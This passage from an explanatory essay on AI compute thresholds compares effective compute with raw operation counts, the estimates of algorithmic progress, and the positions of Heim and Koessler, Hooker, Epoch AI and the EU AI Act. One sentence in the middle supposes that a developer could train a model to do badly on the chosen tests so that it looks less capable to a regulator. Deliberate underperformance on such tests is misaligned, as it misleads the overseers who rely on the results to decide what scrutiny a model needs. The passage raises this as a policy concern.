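As a shortcut, a regulator without a reference curve could multiply a training run's operations by how much training methods have improved since the reference year. Recent estimates of this improvement range from about 3 to about 60 times a year.

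If the reference method were two years old, a run of 2 × 10^26 operations would have an effective compute of 1.8 × 10^27 at the low rate and 7.2 × 10^29 at the high rate. These results differ by a factor of 400, while the two main estimates of what a 4-bit operation is worth, 0.19 and 0.70, differ by a factor of less than four.

The range is just as awkward for a regulator who wants to lower a plain threshold each year to keep it at the same level of capability. After three years, a threshold of 10^26 would fall to 3.7 × 10^24 at the low rate or about 5 × 10^20 at the high rate. A single H100 could reach the lower figure in about two weeks. That is too low to be a sensible threshold for frontier models, so the highest estimates presumably don't hold for every ability or over several years.

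Part of the disagreement is probably about what to measure. An estimate based on loss leaves out most of the gains from reasoning training, while one based on benchmarks includes them. A student model distilled from a strong teacher can look like a huge advance in efficiency if the estimate leaves out the teacher's compute. In 2024, Heim and Koessler could cite only a few papers on the subject and found no agreement on which measure of performance to use or at what stage of a model's life to apply it.

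### Who would measure it, and when

If developers chose the reference method and the benchmark, each would have an incentive to pick ones that gave its own models a low figure. A regulator making these choices would need staff who could train the reference models and defend the curve against a company's objections. Heim and Koessler doubt that regulators have that expertise yet. They suggest that researchers might one day agree on a standard basket of benchmarks, much as statisticians use a basket of goods to measure prices.

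Someone would also have to decide what help a model gets during the test. The same model can score very differently with and without a prompt that asks it to reason step by step, and fine-tuning can greatly raise its effective compute for little extra training. A developer could deliberately lower the effective compute figure by training the model to do badly on the chosen tests, but it would be much harder to lower a count of operations on purpose.

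Timing is a bigger obstacle. A developer knows N and D before training starts, so it can tell a regulator months ahead that a run will exceed a threshold. Effective compute, however, depends on how well the trained model performs. Developers can forecast loss from smaller runs, but Hooker argues that scaling laws have proved reliable only for loss, and that forecasts of particular abilities are often wrong. A developer near the threshold might not learn that it should have notified the regulator before training until the run is over.

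Publishing a model's effective compute could also give away trade secrets. If outsiders knew that the model in the earlier table took 5 × 10^25 operations and had an effective compute of 1.26 × 10^26, they could work out that the developer's methods were 2.5 times as efficient as the reference. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler recommend against using effective compute in regulation for now, although they call it a highly promising measure for further research.

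### Revising a plain threshold

A regulator can account for better training methods without measuring each model's effective compute, by keeping a plain count of operations and periodically changing the threshold. The AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold in response to "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler think regulators should consider at least every couple of months whether to change the threshold.

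They point out that it isn't obvious whether the threshold should go up or down. Better methods can produce a more dangerous model with the same number of operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But a lower threshold covers more small companies and costs more to oversee. Regulators may also learn that models they once worried about are fairly harmless, or society may get better at defending itself, and either would be a reason to raise the threshold.

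Heim and Koessler criticize the AI Act's reference to hardware efficiency. More efficient hardware, like 8-bit training, makes operations cheaper, which lets more developers reach the threshold but doesn't make the resulting models any safer.

Hooker prefers a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as one that covers the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked by an index of several measures including compute. This guarantees that some current models receive scrutiny and avoids repeated arguments over a fixed number. However, a developer's status would depend on what its competitors released that year, so it would be even harder to predict than under effective compute.

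Epoch AI accepts that updating the threshold periodically could deal with progress in pretraining if nothing else changed, but doubts that this is enough when distillation, reasoning training and synthetic data affect some models far more than others. A single threshold can't fit two developers if one gets ten times as much as the other from the same number of operations.

### Using the count only to trigger tests

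Heim and Koessler address the inaccuracy of raw counts mainly by using them only to decide which models need further assessment. A model above their threshold would have to go through notification, capability tests and a risk assessment, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. They criticise Hooker for judging thresholds as if they were meant to measure risk precisely. Epoch AI likewise says that the purpose of a threshold could be to identify models that deserve scrutiny, and expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that use the most compute.

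With this design, the regulator doesn't need to know exactly how much a 4-bit operation should count. If equal counting overstates a 4-bit run, the developer has to test a model that turns out to be weaker than expected. If bit-length weighting understates an 8-bit run by 40%, a capable model may go untested.

The design's weakness is that models below the threshold are never tested, so testing can't identify those that the threshold wrongly excludes. A distilled model, for example, could match a much larger one and remain well below the threshold. Counting the teacher model's compute would help, as would using criteria other than compute. The AI Act lets the Commission consider a model's capabilities, data and number of users when deciding whether it poses a systemic risk. Epoch AI also suggests regulating whole organisations, or the uses of AI where serious harm could occur, so that less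 depends on how compute is counted for a single training run.
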